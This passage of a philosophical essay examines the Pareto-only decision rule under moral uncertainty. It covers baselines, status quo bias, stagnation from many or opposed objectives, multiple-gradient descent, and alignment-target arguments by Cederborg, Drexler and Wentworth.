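| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |

With these credences, MEC gives 2.2 for the left and 1.2 for the right. The robot has too little computing power to forecast reliably, so the paper adjusts the credences. Three of the four scores depend on forecasts, and the paper multiplies their weights by 0.1. The fourth, two-level utilitarianism's score for the right, comes from a simple rule to save lives and keeps its full weight. The robot then rescales the weights for each room so that they add up to 1. The weights for the left are still 0.6 and 0.4, but those for the right become about 0.13 and 0.87. The left still gets 2.2 and the right now gets 2.61, so the robot goes right even though both theories score the left higher, which violates weak Pareto.

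Szabo and Modgil, who wrote the paper, see the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. They give the example of the University of California, Berkeley, where they say women had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. In the robot's case, the right-hand room does better because most of its weight comes from the theory with the higher numbers. They conclude that the violation is not a defect and that methods which ignore context are too limited.

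The reversal depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Adding one point to both of act utilitarianism's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but it raises the left to 2.8 and the right only to about 2.74, so the robot goes left again. A bad forecast is also a reason to doubt a theory's score for an act, but not obviously a reason to doubt the theory itself. If the robot lowered two-level utilitarianism's uncertain 4 to below 3, that theory would favour the right, and there would be no agreement to violate. The example does show a weakness in unanimity. Both theories favour the left because of the same forecast that the blockade will last, so their agreement gives no protection if that forecast is wrong.

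### Four baselines for the trustee

The third premise does not specify a baseline for "making things worse." Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same problem in their bargaining model, which needs a disagreement point. Theories don't really negotiate, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several possible disagreement points, and each could also serve as a baseline for the Pareto-only rule.

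One possible baseline is doing nothing, which need not preserve the status quo. If the present arrangement depends on a lease that the trustee has to renew, doing nothing lets the lease lapse, and the score falls to 0 by Ann's wishes but stays at 2 by Ben's. Another baseline is the lowest score by each objective among the available options, which is 1 for both Ann and Ben. A third is to draw an objective at random, with chances equal to the agent's credences, and choose the option that scores highest by it. The trustee would then choose C with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4, which gives expected scores of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 by Ann's wishes and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 by Ben's.

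| Baseline | Scores (Ann, Ben) | Permitted among S, A, C and D | Chances of C no worse than the baseline in a lottery between C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (2, 2) | A | 1/9 to 8/9 |
| Doing nothing | (0, 2) | S, A, D | 0 to 8/9 |
| Worst for each | (1, 1) | S, A, C, D | 0 to 1 |
| Random draw | (6.4, 4.6) | none | 0.6 only, which is the baseline itself |

The deed, the wishes and the credences are the same in every row. If the baseline is doing nothing, Ann's baseline score is 0, because that is what she would have scored without the lease. The trustee may then choose D, even though it lowers her score from the 2 she has now to 1. If the baseline is the worst score on each objective, the rule forbids almost nothing, because an option fails only if it is the worst, or tied for worst, on every objective.

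The random draw is a much more demanding baseline, and it depends on the credences that the rule was supposed to avoid. If the trustee were 99% sure of Ann, the scores would be 9.91 and 1.09, so an unlikely objective would have much less power to block change than it has under the status quo. The draw can still leave room for improvement. With equal credences, for example, the trustee could choose a compromise that scored 7 by both Ann's and Ben's wishes over the draw. The draw may not be well defined if two options tie for best under one objective, since the other objectives may score those options differently.

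Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention the option that is best apart from moral considerations. For Kira, that might be the dish she would most enjoy. If it is the pork pie, she has to eat it, because every other dish is worse on the human-centred theory. This holds even though 60% of her credence is in theories that forbid the pie.

They advise selecting whichever disagreement point makes the resulting theory satisfactory. This is reasonable when building a model. But an agent that chooses its baseline by looking at which changes each baseline would permit can't then cite the rule as an independent reason for refusing a change. Sometimes the facts determine the baseline. The law may specify what happens to a fund if its trustee does not act, and an agent that expects to learn more may have a natural baseline in what it would do without the new information.

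### Does the status quo deserve protection?

Most people who find the Pareto-only rule attractive probably have the status quo in mind as the baseline. The oldest objection to this is that the status quo may be unjust. Sen points out that the Pareto criterion does not take into account how benefits are distributed. Suppose an earlier trustee was bribed to adopt C, so that Ann's score is now 10 and Ben's is 1. C is efficient, so the new trustee has to leave it in place. Adding a theory of justice that condemns the bribe to the list of objectives would not help, because Ann's wishes would still rank a change below C, and the rule forbids a change if even one objective ranks it lower. Similarly, an agent with any credence in a theory that respects slaveholders' property could not free slaves if that theory ranked freeing them below the status quo.

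Bostrom and Ord suspect that people often prefer the status quo merely because it is the status quo. Their *reversal test* applies to anything that can be raised or lowered. If someone thinks that raising it would be bad overall and that lowering it would be too, they should explain why the present level is better than those nearby, since very few levels can be. Their example is a safe way of raising human intelligence. Some people think that this would have bad consequences overall, but hardly anyone wants to make people less intelligent.

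The test applies less directly to the Pareto-only rule. Suppose the trustee currently chooses between C and D by tossing a fair coin. Raising the chance of C would lower Ben's expected score and reducing it would lower Ann's, so the rule forbids both. A defender of the rule doesn't have to claim that either change would be bad overall, only that the trustee cannot tell whether it would be. But the defender still has to explain why her ignorance justifies keeping the chance at 50%, when the same reasoning would have justified keeping it at 30% or 70% if she had started there.

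A bias towards the status quo can also enter through the objectives. In a survey of Californian electricity customers that Bostrom and Ord cite, one group had much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the high-reliability group preferred the service they already had, and fewer than 6% preferred the other group's service, despite its lower rates. In the low-reliability group, almost the same shares preferred their own service and the other group's. If a company used these answers as its candidate objectives, it would find few Pareto improvements, partly because customers had grown used to the service they had.

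Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* relies on the fact that "status quo" can mean either the present level of a trait or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. In their example, a chemical in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and a permanent therapy would exactly offset the damage. Using the therapy seems right. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless someone poisons the water again. Hardly anyone would favour that. But then it is hard to see why using the therapy would have been wrong if there had been no chemical, since the result is the same.

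Suppose an agent has some credence in a theory on which more intelligence is always better, and some in a theory on which the original level is best. If its baseline is the original level, the agent has to keep poisoning the water, because letting intelligence rise is a loss on the second theory. If its baseline is what happens without intervention, it may use the therapy against the chemical, since that is better on both theories. It must then let intelligence rise, because stopping the rise is a loss on the first theory. Yet if there had never been a chemical, the agent could not, under the same baseline, have used the therapy to reach that higher level directly.

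### Expectations, irreversibility and consent

People make plans around the status quo, which is a better reason to keep it than habit. Ben may have signed a tenancy because he expected the present arrangement to continue, and moving to C would disrupt his plans as well as his finances. Bostrom and Ord accept that such transition costs can justify keeping the status quo. For example, they say the United States might be right not to adopt the metric system even though it is better. They also point out that a one-time transition cost may bring permanent benefits.

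But if Ben's score for C already includes the disruption to his plans, his expectations can't count against C a second time. They may support notice or compensation more readily than a veto. How the expectations arose also matters. Ann may have planned in good faith around the money the bribe brought her. That is a reason to treat her gently, but it doesn't give her a permanent right to the money.

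Irreversibility is a reason for caution when the agent can expect to learn more. Suppose a court will rule on the deed within a year, and the trustee cannot recover the fund once she commits it. Choosing C now gives an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 by whichever wishes turn out to bind her. If she waits at S and then follows the ruling, she scores 10 from then on. Unless the year's delay is very harmful, she should wait. But this is an ordinary expected-value calculation that trades the scales one for one, and it supports waiting only while a ruling is on the way. The original trustee has to act before any court decides. Waiting can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies while the doctors deliberate. Bostrom and Ord add that uncertainty about consequences favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, because things may also turn out better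 than anyone predicted.

The rule can also be defended by appeal to consent. Ann and Ben could each agree to a Pareto improvement without giving anything up, while C would have to be imposed on Ben. This argument matters for people because they can refuse, but it has no clear meaning for moral theories. Even among people, a Pareto improvement need not be a change that everyone has agreed to. Ben could reasonably reject as unfair the lottery that gives Ann the whole expected gain, and he did not consent to the bribe that left him with a score of 1. His refusal has most force when it protects something he has a right to. In that case, the baseline should be what Ann and Ben are each entitled to, which may be quite different from what they have now.

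## When no change is permitted

When the trustee's baseline was a random draw between Ann's wishes and Ben's, the Pareto-only rule permitted none of her four options. *Stagnation* is the state in which the rule permits no change, however much most candidate objectives would gain. If the trustee had a hundred candidate objectives, she would have to reject a change that gained eight points on ninety-nine of them and lost one point on the last.

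Stagnation occurs exactly when P(b) is empty, that is, when the baseline is Pareto-efficient. Sometimes this is harmless. A trustee who moves from S to the fair coin toss between C and D has to stop there because no Pareto improvements are left. But a baseline can be efficient and still bad, like the arrangement the bribed trustee left behind. Bad baselines are more likely to be efficient if some objectives are opposites of each other, or if there are too many objectives.

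### Opposed objectives

Suppose Ben is spiteful, and his score for every option is the negative of Ann's. Any change that raises one score lowers the other, so the rule can permit only changes that leave both scores the same. The same holds whenever uⱼ(x) = c − k·uᵢ(x) for some constant c and some positive k, because a score's zero point and unit don't affect whether it rises or falls.

Two theories can be opposed without either involving spite. One theory of punishment might hold that justice requires an offender to serve every year of a long sentence, while another holds that each year in prison is an evil. No reform that changes only the length of sentences can satisfy both. If the theories share other aims, though, a package that shortened sentences and also did a great deal for victims might be better on both. If they are exactly opposed, they share no aims, so no package can satisfy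 both.

Because credences make no difference under the rule once an objective is on the list, the spiteful Ben blocks every change that matters to Ann even if the trustee has only 0.1% credence that his wishes bind her. Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* describes the extreme case, in which the agent considers so many utility functions that the negative of each one is also on the list. Any change that is better by one function is worse by its negative, so there are no Pareto improvements. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning techniques. A model flexible enough to represent a function can usually represent its negative too.

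An opposed pair can cause a problem for the Nash bargaining solution even when a change doesn't affect the pair. This solution chooses the option with the highest product of gains over the baseline. If the pair gains nothing, the product is zero, however much everyone else gains. The Pareto-only rule would permit such a change, but its Nash product is no higher than the baseline's.

### The geometry of small changes

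Objectives can also rule out every change when no two of them are opposites. Suppose the trustee decides how much to spend on a house and on its garden. Ann wants more spent on the house, Ben wants more on the garden, and Carol wants less spent overall. If the trustee changes the house budget by h and the garden budget by g, Ann's score changes by h, Ben's by g and Carol's by −(h + g). No one loses only if h and g are both at least zero and their sum is at most zero, so both must be zero and neither budget can change.

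Any two of the three could agree on some change. Ann and Ben would both gain if the trustee spent more on everything, and Ann and Carol would both gain if the trustee added a dollar to the house budget and took two from the garden.

When an agent can adjust d quantities, each objective has a *gradient*, a list of d numbers giving the direction in which its score rises fastest. A small step raises the score if the angle between the step and the gradient is less than 90 degrees. So a small step that improves every objective exists only if all the gradients lie strictly on the same side of some plane through the origin, a region called an open half-space. The gradients of Ann, Ben and Carol are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). No half-plane contains all three, so no small step improves all three objectives.

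*Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) includes an equivalent test, which is to check whether some weighted average of the gradients equals zero, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If one does, no step improves every objective. A step that improved them all would have a positive component along the average gradient, which is impossible when that average is zero. For Ann, Ben and Carol, weights of one third each give zero.

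These conditions concern steps that improve *every* objective. The rule also permits steps that improve some and leave the rest unaffected, such as a step at right angles to an opposed pair.

An agent can still improve two nearly opposed objectives at once, but only slowly. If their gradients are 170 degrees apart, the steps that improve both lie within a wedge of 10 degrees. The best compromise is 85 degrees from each gradient, so each score rises at about 9% of the speed it would if the agent followed that objective alone.

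### Multiple-gradient descent

Engineers who train one machine learning model on several tasks face the same problem, since a change that helps with one task may hurt another. Multiple-gradient descent is a procedure for finding changes that help with every task. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) credits it to a 2012 paper by Désidéri, while *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), a survey, traces it to work by Fliege and Svaiter in 2000. The procedure has three steps, described here in terms of scores to raise.

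1. Compute the gradient of each objective at the present point.
2. Among all weighted averages of the gradients, find the shortest.
3. If its length is zero, stop. Otherwise take a small step along it and start again.

With only Ann and Carol, the shortest average gives a weight of 0.6 to Ann's gradient and 0.4 to Carol's, which yields (0.2, −0.4). These weights come from the geometry and do not depend on credences. The procedure therefore moves money out of the garden twice as fast as it puts money into the house, and Ann's and Carol's scores both rise at a rate of 0.2. When Ben is included, the shortest average is zero and the procedure stops.

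The units of each person's scores affect which direction the procedure picks, but not whether a common direction exists. If Carol's scores were doubled, the procedure would take only $1.50 from the garden for each dollar added to the house. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) gives a formula that explains why. The procedure chooses the step that maximizes the smallest gain to any objective, minus a penalty for the step's length. This is maximin applied to gains, so it needs a way to compare gains across objectives.

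The procedure may also stop too early. The survey points out that when the objectives are not convex, a stopping point need not be on the Pareto frontier. Selling the house and buying a better one might suit Ann, Ben and Carol, even though no small adjustment to the budgets does. An agent that considers only small changes can therefore get stuck when the Pareto-only rule would permit a large one.

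### How many objectives are too many?

Wendel (1962) calculated how often n random directions in d dimensions fit in one half-space. The probability is

2^−(n−1) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m.

*Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) explains the result by counting regions. With three objectives and two adjustable quantities, each gradient has a line through the origin at right angles to it. The three lines cut the plane into six regions, and all steps within a region produce the same pattern of gains and losses. There are eight conceivable patterns, so two never occur. If each gradient is equally likely to point either way along its own line, every pattern is equally likely to be missing, so the pattern in which everyone gains occurs with probability 6/8, or 75%. Ann,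 Ben and Carol are an example of the other 25%, where no step benefits all three.

The formula also gives the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which makes its behavior easier to understand. The results for ten adjustable quantities are as follows.

| Number of objectives | Chance that some small step improves them all |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
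| 30 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

The chance that some change is permitted is always 100% when there are no more objectives than adjustable quantities, and 50% when there are twice as many objectives as quantities. Beyond that, it falls quickly. An agent with a hundred quantities to adjust would have an even chance with two hundred objectives, so having more ways to act protects against stagnation.

The calculation assumes that the directions are independent and that each is as likely as its reverse. It also assumes that the gradients don't line up in special ways and that the agent can raise or lower every quantity. Cover and Efron assume slightly less than independence, only that reversing any of the gradients leaves the probabilities unchanged. Moral theories don't meet even this weaker condition, because the fact that nine theories favour less pain is good evidence that a tenth does.

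Objectives that share aims are more likely to have a common direction. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) builds on a 2001 proof by Wagner and Welzl that Wendel's figure is the lowest the chance can be for independent draws from any single continuous distribution, including one that favours some directions over others. If a proportion α of objectives drawn from the distribution would be opposed to the most widely shared direction, the chance that n objectives have a common direction is at least (1 − α)ⁿ. When α is 1%, forty objectives have at least a 67% chance, compared with 0.05% for random directions.

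But shared aims only postpone the problem unless α is zero. Hayakawa and colleagues also prove that the chance falls below 2^−d once n reaches 3d/α. With ten quantities and 1% opposition, the chance is less than one in a thousand for 3,000 objectives.

These results still depend on the objectives being independent. For twenty objectives made up of ten random ones and their exact opposites, Wendel's formula would give a 50% chance that some change is permitted, but the true chance is zero because any change that improves one objective worsens its opposite. Moral theories often develop in reaction to one another, so an agent shouldn't assume that Wendel's figure is a worst case.

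### Many objectives from a few people

Even two people can supply many objectives. Bernheim and Rangel's proposal allows an economist to treat someone who chooses inconsistently as a set of selves, and to count a change as better for her only if no self objects. Mandler's *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics* (2016) shows how this affects the Pareto test.

Suppose Ann values an apple at between one and two loaves of bread, depending on her mood, and Ben values one at between one and a half and three. If Ann sells Ben an apple, she needs at least two loaves to satisfy all her selves, and he can pay at most one and a half to satisfy all of his. If Ben sells, he needs three and she can pay only one, so they don't trade. If each of them had a single price, they would trade whenever the prices differed, and only a thin set of allocations would be efficient. With overlapping ranges,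 moving a few apples between them usually leaves the ranges overlapping, so the nearby allocations are efficient too.

Mandler proves that, under fairly general conditions, every allocation close to an efficient one is also efficient, and that in some cases every allocation is. The usual lessons of economic policy then no longer hold. For example, if a factory begins to pollute slightly, the previously efficient allocation remains efficient. Mandler's remedy is to add up utilities, but this requires someone to judge how much each person gains from an extra apple compared with the others, which is the kind of comparison the Pareto-only rule was meant to avoid.

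### When every policy is efficient

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a more extreme result. They consider an agent that repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, without knowing what kind of environment it is in. A policy specifies the agent's action after every possible history. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some weight to every computable environment, follows a Pareto-optimal (Pareto-efficient) policy, with environments in place of candidate objectives. Leike and Hutter show that this doesn't set AIXI apart, because *every* policy is Pareto-optimal in any class of environments that contains all the computable ones.

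The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that some policy Q is a Pareto improvement on a policy P. The two policies must differ somewhere, so there is a history after which they choose different actions. We can construct an environment that produces exactly this history when the agent follows either policy. If the agent then takes P's action, the environment gives a reward of 1 forever. If it takes any other action, the reward is 0 forever. P does better than Q in this environment, which belongs to the class because a computer could simulate it. So Q is not a Pareto improvement on P. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because each one favors one policy over a rival.

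The same construction works for candidate objectives. For any departure from the trustee's present policy, there is a possible objective that scores 1 if she sticks to the policy at that point and 0 if she doesn't. If her list contains all objectives of this kind, then for each departure it contains one that rules it out. Leike and Hutter's objection to Pareto optimality is that every policy satisfies it, whereas the trustee's problem is that the Pareto-only rule permits no change from her baseline, whatever that baseline is.

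If the rule lists every objective with a credence above zero, an agent that refuses to rule anything out completely has to list even objectives that hardly anyone believes in, such as a trustee's duty to renew a lease because it is Tuesday. Restricting the list to simple objectives may not help, because a buddy environment needs only a finite number of states.

An agent could escape stagnation by giving outlandish objectives very little weight, but it would need good reasons for the weights it chose. Leike and Hutter also examine this approach, using a weighted average over environments, and find that the ranking of policies depends heavily on the weights. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some set of weights makes it almost the best.

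### Cederborg's argument about billions of people

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that stagnation is certain when the objectives are those of humanity as a whole. The argument is part of a criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. In one version of that idea, each person has a delegate who negotiates over what the AI should do, and the delegates assume that a random draw will settle the vote if they fail to agree. This gives an advantage to people who want to hurt others. If Bill would use a win in the draw to make everyone suffer, the other delegates will offer him a lot to vote for something else, and the worse his threat, the more they will offer.

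One suggested fix is to let delegates consider only Pareto improvements, which would rule out Bill's threat. Cederborg replies that this would also rule out every other option, because anything a powerful AI might do, including nothing, would make things worse for someone.

A disagreement between two people can be enough to leave no permitted change. Bob believes that a being as powerful as the AI has a duty to punish heretics, and he would rather have no such AI than one that neglects its duty. Dave is a heretic who doesn't want to be punished. Suppose the baseline is a world without the AI. If the AI punishes Dave, he is worse off than under the baseline. If it doesn't, the outcome is worse than the baseline in Bob's view, even if the AI does nothing, because it is still neglecting its duty.

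In the last case, the Pareto-only rule may forbid every option and leave the agent no fallback. The agent is supposed to stay at the baseline when no option passes, but once the AI exists, a world without it may no longer be available. The baseline could instead be whatever happens if the AI exists and does nothing, so that inaction is always allowed. Cederborg answers that someone else may share Bob's views but not regard a machine that never acts as an agent with duties. That person would object to the AI as soon as it did anything other than punish, so every other option is still blocked.

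Another reply is that preferences like Bob's might not survive reflection. Bob already lives alongside unpunished heretics and trades with them, and he might drop the idea of heresy if he knew more about the world. Cederborg thinks Bob's view is a basic value, not a mistaken belief, so new facts need not change it. Everyone like Bob would also have to change their mind, not just most of them. If a million people held his view, and each had an independent 99.999% chance of giving it up, the chance that all of them would give it up is about 0.005%.

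The reply would be stronger if people's changes of mind were correlated. For example, if the view rested on a factual error that anyone would discover after enough thought, everyone would abandon it. But the AI's designers can't choose a form of reflection just because it gets rid of inconvenient views, since that would remove Bob's objective from the list while appearing to respect it.

Economists rarely meet this difficulty because, when they judge whether a reform is a Pareto improvement, they rarely count preferences such as wanting heretics to burn. Leaving out such preferences makes the test usable, but it requires a judgement about which of a person's preferences deserve weight, and the Pareto test can't supply one. Bob's case is also hard to classify, since he objects partly to being ruled by something he considers wicked.

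The argument is much weaker for moral theories. As Cederborg says, it would be surprising to find someone who takes seriously a theory whose goal is to hurt another theory, whereas among billions of people some will certainly want to hurt others.

### Drexler and the effect of abundance

Eric Drexler is far more optimistic about finding changes that benefit nearly everyone. In his 2018 London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he asks what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He developed his answer in a 2024 essay with the same title.

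When two parties divide a fixed quantity, their interests are exactly opposed, and any division that uses it all up is efficient. If the total grows, both can gain. For example, if they start with half each and the total grows by 50%, both gain as long as each gets more than a third of the new total. If it grows a thousandfold, each needs only more than 0.05% to gain.

Growth also weakens the motive to fight over shares. Drexler values resources on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling is worth the same. When the total grows by half, taking 90% instead of an equal share more than doubles a party's gain. When the total grows a thousandfold, taking 90% adds less than 9% to the gain, which is hardly worth the risk of a war.

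But Drexler's standard is weaker than the Pareto-only rule. He describes futures in which "(almost) everyone is better off, and (almost) no one is worse off". If a change made one person in a million worse off, the Pareto-only rule would let any of about eight thousand people block it. Abundance also doesn't help with every objection. Drexler recognises that some people care about having more than others, though he thinks high living standards for all would make this easier to accommodate. He regards the desire for power over others as a more serious problem. Bob's demand is for power over others, and no quantity of resources would meet it.

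Abundance can even turn a large number of parties into an advantage. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can use it for simulations of themselves or for something that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Suppose each person values a galaxy of happy civilisations, wherever it is, at a thousandth of a galaxy of their own simulations. Nobody has a selfish reason to switch alone, because they would give up one unit of value for 0.001. But if everybody switches, each person gets a million times 0.001, or 1,000 units instead of one, so the joint change is a large Pareto improvement.

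Someone who placed no value on the happy civilisations would lose by switching, but the others could let him keep his galaxy and switch without him. Only someone who *dislikes* happy civilisations elsewhere could block the change. Stagnation therefore depends less on how many parties there are than on how many object to what the others do with their own shares.

### A minimum credence for a veto

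An agent that stagnates can relax the rule, for example by giving a veto only to objectives above some minimum credence. Credences add up to 1, so a threshold of 5% leaves at most twenty objectives. If the agent has ten quantities to adjust and the objectives' directions are random, this restores at least an even chance of finding a common improvement. The threshold also deals with buddy objectives and with a spiteful Ben who has a credence of 0.1%. It doesn't help when two opposed objectives are both above the threshold.

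An agent that ignores objectives below a credence threshold loses the guarantee that a change is no worse by the correct objective. The loss may be small if the agent excludes only a few remote possibilities, but if it has a hundred objectives with a credence of 1% each, a threshold of 5% excludes all of them and nothing restrains it. As with the 1% cut-off considered earlier, the result also depends on how finely the agent divides its theories. A claimant with a 4% chance of owning the trustee's fund would lose all protection, which is harder to defend than ignoring an unlikely theory.

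### Supermajorities

The agent could instead add up the credences of the objectives that do worse under a change and permit the change if the total is small enough. Splitting a theory in two then makes no difference. Ann's 60% is enough for a move to C if the trustee requires a simple majority of her credence to favor a change, but not if she requires two thirds.

Political economists have studied the same choice for voters. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock begin from unanimity and ask why a rational person would accept anything less. Raising the required majority reduces the harm she can expect from decisions that others impose on her, and under unanimity that harm falls to zero. But it also makes agreement harder to reach, particularly when each holdout can demand concessions. She should choose the majority that minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the burden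 of reaching agreement. An agent in moral doubt avoids most of that burden because it doesn't have to bargain with moral theories, but requiring unanimity among them still makes it forgo gains.

Rae (1969) asked which voting rule gives a voter the best chance of getting her way, if it is equally bad for a proposal she supports to fail and for one she opposes to pass. If five voters each support a proposal with probability one half, unanimity disappoints a voter 47% of the time, always by blocking something she wanted. Majority rule disappoints her 31% of the time.

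Defenders of the Pareto-only rule think being overruled is worse than being blocked, so they would reject Rae's assumption. When four voters support a proposal and one opposes it, unanimity blocks four people to avoid overruling one. With equal stakes, this is worthwhile only if being overruled is more than four times as bad as being blocked. With a hundred voters and one opponent, it would have to be more than ninety-nine times as bad. The case for a strict veto therefore weakens as the list of objectives grows, which is also when stagnation is most likely.

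But stakes are often unequal, and a supermajority rule doesn't limit what the minority can lose. Cederborg imagines a 51% majority that agrees on everything and would mildly prefer the other 49% to suffer as much as possible. In ordinary politics, the majority wouldn't risk a civil war for something it hardly cares about. A powerful AI that always did what the majority preferred would remove that risk, and the minority would suffer. Requiring 90% agreement would protect any minority larger than 10%, but smaller minorities would be in the same position as the 49%.

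### Compensation

If a change produces large gains, the winners can compensate the losers. Suppose there are nine heretics, one fanatic, and a machine that will make twenty cakes. The fanatic's score is the number of cakes he gets minus the number the heretics get. If each heretic gets one cake, the fanatic needs nine to be no worse off. If he gets the remaining eleven, his score rises by two and each heretic's rises by one, so making the cakes and dividing them this way is a Pareto improvement.

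Compensation fully preserves the rule's guarantee if the agent actually provides it, but it rewards people for objecting. The fanatic ends up with more than half of the cakes *because* he resents what the heretics receive, and if he resented it twice as much, he would need eighteen cakes to be no worse off. Compensation also fails with someone like Bob, whom no amount would satisfy. Moral theories can't receive payments, so an agent has to compensate them by changing another part of the option or by making deals across several decisions.

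In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests that don't require actual compensation. On Kaldor's version, a change is an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off. This avoids most stagnation but leaves the losers worse off. Such tests usually measure gains and losses by what people would pay, so money becomes the exchange rate, and a rich person's mild wish can outweigh a poor person's urgent need. It isn't clear what would serve the role of money between two moral theories. An agent that can narrow the range of reasonable exchange rates may do better to use that range directly.

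### Winning coalitions

For an agent whose list contains the exact negative of every objective, Demski tentatively suggests a "winning coalition". The agent would apply the Pareto test only to a chosen subset of the objectives, designed to include the correct one with very high probability. (In the rest of the proposal, the objectives bargain over what the agent should do as it learns.)

The agent's credences limit how high that probability can be, because a useful coalition can contain only one member of each opposed pair. If the agent's credence in each pair splits 99 to 1, it can cover 99% of its credence by always choosing the likelier member, but if each pair splits 60 to 40, no useful coalition covers more than 60%. The method therefore works well for an agent that already has a good idea of what is right and has listed the negatives only because it could not rule them out.

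The choice of members can also determine what the agent does. Suppose the trustee thinks it equally likely that Ann's, Ben's or Carol's wishes are the ones that bind her. Any two of them form a coalition that covers two thirds of her credence. With Ann and Ben, she can spend more on both the house and the garden. With Ann and Carol, she can cut the garden budget to pay for the house. Her equal credences give her no reason to prefer one coalition to the other, and whoever she leaves out has no protection in later decisions while the coalition stays the same. Under a supermajority rule, someone who is outvoted on one decision may be in the majority on the next.

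## Decisions made one after another

An agent can apply the Pareto-only rule to a series of decisions, using the result of each as the baseline for the next. No step lowers any objective's score, so no score can end up lower than it started. Each move the agent accepts also raises at least one score, so the total rises whatever units the scores are measured in, and the agent never returns to an option it has left.

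The agent's final position depends on the order in which it receives offers. Suppose the trustee is at S, which scores (2, 2) by Ann's and Ben's wishes, and accepts every offer that the rule permits. If someone offers her (9, 2), she takes it, because Ann's score rises and Ben's stays the same. If they then offer her (2, 9), she refuses, because Ann's score would fall by seven. If the offers had come in the opposite order, she would have ended at (2, 9). Whoever controls the order decides whether Ann or Ben gets the entire gain.

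### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent of this kind as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. In its example, one member cares only whether a pizza has pepperoni, and the other only whether it has mushrooms. If the committee has a plain cheese pizza and someone offers pepperoni, it accepts, and then it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom. If the first offer is mushroom, it keeps mushroom. In either case it would accept a pizza with both.

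Wentworth was responding to a common argument that any agent without a utility function can be exploited. The argument holds for agents with cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x will pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, with less money. The committee's preferences have no cycle, so nobody can trade it into a sure loss. But no utility function over toppings describes its preferences. If pepperoni and mushroom had equal utility, the committee would be willing to swap one for the other, but it refuses to swap in either direction.

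Wentworth also argues for the converse. If an agent has finitely many options, has no cycles in its preferences, and keeps what it has whenever it lacks a preference, then some committee with vetoes makes exactly the same choices. The smallest such committee has as many members as the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example. The agent therefore behaves as if it followed the Pareto-only rule for some list of objectives, even if it has never thought about objectives.

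Wentworth handles choices that depend on history by including the history in the description of the options. Someone might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, and Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if "New York, reached from Washington" and "New York, reached from Philadelphia" are treated as different states. Similarly, past trades in a financial market determine how wealth is spread among the traders, which affects what the market as a whole will hold, even at the same prices. For the trustee, the baseline is the record of past choices. Two trustees with the same deed and credences may respond differently to the same offer because they accepted different offers earlier.

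### A move the trustee refuses to pass through

The committee never suffers a sure loss, but it can miss a sure gain. Suppose the trustee can reach A, which scores (3, 3), only by first selling a building that Ben uses. If she stopped after the sale, at position G, the scores would be (5, 1). Passing through G on the way to A does not lower the final scores.

Both moves fail the Pareto-only rule when judged one step at a time. Going from S to G lowers Ben's score from 2 to 1, and going from G to A lowers Ann's from 5 to 3. So the trustee stays at (2, 2), although she could have reached (3, 3), which scores higher on both Ann's wishes and Ben's.

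An agent that swaps freely between unranked options has the opposite problem. It might start at A, swap A for G, and then swap G for S, ending up worse off by both objectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* makes the general point that individually defensible decisions can combine badly when options are incommensurable. The step-by-step rule forbids swaps between unranked options, which protects a trustee who starts at A but leaves one who starts at S stuck.

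### Randomized contracts

Four years after proposing the committee, Wentworth concluded that missed gains of this kind undermine it. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members would do better to sign a contract in advance that gives up some of their vetoes. The paper's example is two people, David and John, sharing a pizza.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
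|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David start with a cheese topping and are offered a randomly chosen replacement three times. They accept only if both prefer the new topping. Their preferences over mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni follow the same pattern as those over S, G and A. John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

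Under the contract, John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. This may be a bad deal for one of them. For example, if chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni are much more common than chances to move from mushroom to anchovy, David loses a lot of anchovy and gets little in return. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have the two draw lots when they sign, so that each gives up his veto only with a certain probability. They choose the probabilities so that anchovy is exactly as likely as before.

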